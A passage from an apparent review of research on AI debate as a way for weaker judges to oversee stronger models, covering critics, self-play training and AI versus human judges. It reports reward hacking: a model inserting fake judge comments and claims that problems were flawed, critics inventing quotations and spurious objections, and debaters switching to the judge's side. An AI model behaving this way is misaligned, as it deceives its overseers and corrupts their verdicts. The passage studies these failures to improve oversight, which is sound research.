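Judges were also worse at spotting a wrong answer that the consultant had chosen than one the researchers had assigned to it. The most likely reason is that questions that mislead a strong model are also hard for a weak one. Experiments with assigned answers therefore probably make an adviser's honest errors look easier to catch than they are.

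### Adding a critic

In May 2026, Ethan Elasky and two colleagues published *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their experiments, a *proposer* wrote a solution to a problem, and a *critic*, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. Neither had to defend an assigned side. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge could see everything relevant except the answer key.

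The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, calculated from the published error rates. The second column shows the score of a judge who approves every solution, and the last column shows how often the critic was right to agree or disagree.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Approve everything | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
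| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63 | 76 | 81 | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61 | 63 | 70 | 80 | 81 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74 | 78 | 81 | 89 | 88 | 89 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68 | 83 | 82 | 82 | 83 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 65 | 75 | 76 | 77 | 78 | 76 |

A judge that approves every solution can score well when most solutions are right, so the researchers relied mainly on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. On that measure, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. A single critique was enough to produce nearly all of this gain. Where debate helped, the later rebuttals left at least 94% of verdicts unchanged.

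Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checks what the critic says. In the first three rows, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge was with the solution alone. In the other two rows, they were about equally accurate.

One programming task shows how a judge can check a critic's claim. The program had to build a tree with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of its branches. It rejected totals below a minimum, but set that minimum too low. For three points, it allowed a total of 3, although the smallest possible total is 5. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the task and approved the program. After the critic explained the correct minimum, the judge tried three points with a total of 3 and found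 the error.

In another task, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero as a special case, and approved it with 99% confidence. In a sample of this judge's correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 82% of those from consultancy and 31% of those from debate.

The judges in the successful pairs had almost the same final accuracy as their critics, so a judge that simply adopted its critic's opinion would have done about as well. Since nobody had told the critics to mislead, the results are better evidence of whether a judge can use a competent critic than of whether it can resist a dishonest one.

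The size of the benefit also depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence, which made the large Qwen pair's judge reject too many correct solutions when it had no critic. With simpler instructions, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With both simpler instructions and a stronger judge, it fell to 1.9 and was no longer statistically significant. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule about critics.

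### Why most mistakes are approvals

In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and procedures, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong solutions, even though most solutions were right. After a consultancy, Gemini 3 Flash approved about half of the wrong solutions but rejected only about 1% of the right ones. A full debate reduced its approval rate for wrong solutions to 22%.

A judge who hears only the proposer tends to check the points the proposer has chosen to explain. In one puzzle, Opus 4.5 confirmed the parts of the pattern the proposer had already worked through and approved a solution with 165 wrong cells. The model never tested the proposed rule on a training example that would have contradicted it. When Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 saw a solution without any defence, they more often tried to work out the rule themselves, sometimes got it wrong, and rejected many more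 correct solutions.

In training, approving a wrong answer is usually more harmful than rejecting a right one, because the model learns to repeat the wrong answer instead of just missing a chance to learn.

### Training debaters to win

The advocates in these experiments followed written instructions and had not practised on their judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Samuel Arnesen and two colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about stories hidden from the judge. The model debated copies of itself and wrote two versions of each speech. The researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in the model's answer after each version, and trained the model to prefer the more convincing one, without ever telling it which answers were right.

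The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Without this training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were defending a wrong answer.

By the end of training, the debater's estimated chance of beating an average version of itself had risen from 31% to 67%, and the judge had become four percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant in the same way made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first.

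The consultant also seems to have learned tricks that suited one particular judge. Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a model that had not been used in the training. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on which versions of the debater were more persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but much less on the consultants (0.51).

### Training a model whose judge can be fooled

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a more capable model and a harder task. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the share of favourable verdicts was the model's reward. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

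In ordinary training, the model first got better at mathematics and then at fooling the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure known as *reward hacking*. Its solutions included claims that the problems were flawed, authoritative language, and comments that appeared to come from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

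In debate training, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution and was rewarded for the share of verdicts that went against the solver. The judge's verdicts continued to track whether solutions were correct for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

The researchers summarised the improvement as the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the accuracy gap between ordinary training and training on the true answers that a new method closes. The highest accuracies were 72.6% with ordinary training, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on the true answers.

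1. Debate gained 74.7 − 72.6 = 2.1 points over ordinary training.
2. The answer key gained 77.3 − 72.6 = 4.7 points.
3. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 ÷ 4.7, or 45%, of the gap.

The percentage sounds more impressive than a gain of two points, and it compares the methods at their peaks, which nobody could identify without an answer key. An overseer who kept training past the peak would lose more with the ordinary method, so debate's stability matters more than its slightly higher peak.

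The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic's grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but could also stop a critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

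Kenton's team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to its level with the normal judge. Replies had added almost nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, perhaps because those critics had not learned to bluff, so replies had less to correct.

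Learning to persuade the judge of the truth was harder. The researchers separately rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by supporting a solution or attacking it. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions, but it improved only slowly at convincing the judge.

### Arguing for what a model believes

A model that defends a wrong answer may believe a different answer, or it may mistakenly believe the one it defends. If models argue less persuasively for answers they don't believe, debates with assigned sides could make the truth look easier to defend than it would be against an opponent that believes the wrong answer.

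Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They asked four models each question five times, and again in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

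All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may argue more elaborately when they defend a position they don't believe, as people sometimes do when they lie.

The judge's own opinions could also explain the difference in persuasiveness. On a typical question, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side in about 85% of the debates, regardless of which models were arguing. If the debaters and the judge learned similar opinions in training, a model arguing for its own belief was often arguing for the judge's belief too. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether sincerity helps or harms accuracy.

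When the models could choose a side and the description of the judge suggested that the judge would disagree with them, they often switched to the judge's side. An advocate who does this on a factual question would be hardest to catch when the judge starts with a mistaken belief.

### How closely AI judges resemble people

Three of the earlier studies gave human and AI judges the same kind of material, but the two groups did not always respond alike. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate helped both groups equally, but consultancy helped people three times as much as it helped the models. Results from AI judges alone would have correctly shown that debate helps people more than consultancy does, but would have overstated the difference.

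Rahman and colleagues recorded how often GPT-4o agreed with the individual people it was imitating. After a debate, the model and the person agreed on 66% of verdicts. Given how often each was right, they would have agreed on about 61% even if their mistakes had been unrelated, so imitating a person's background and opinions did little to reproduce that person's mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found the clearest difference between human and AI judges. Debate helped people but not most of the models, which already knew many of the answers. The paper suggests that debate may help only when the gap between judge and advocate is moderate, since a judge that is too weak can't evaluate the arguments and one that is too strong doesn't need them. But the study did not deliberately vary the gap, and people and models differ in other ways too.

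If debate fails with an AI judge, that is only weak evidence that it would fail with people, because the model may have already known the answer or been unable to follow an objection that a person would have understood. Repeated success across different judges is more informative, and most of these studies found that debate worked better than advice from a single consultant who is wrong half the time.

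The training results are harder to apply to people. The consultants that Arnesen and colleagues trained learned tricks that carried over poorly from one OpenAI model to another, so there is little reason to expect them to work on a person. Few people would be fooled by a mathematics solution that included a claim that the judge is convinced, but a model trained on human approval might find weaknesses in people that no AI judge has.

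Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways from a small Gemini model overseeing a larger one. They also point out that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. In that case, the AI judge's own mistakes are what matter, because it is not standing in for a person.
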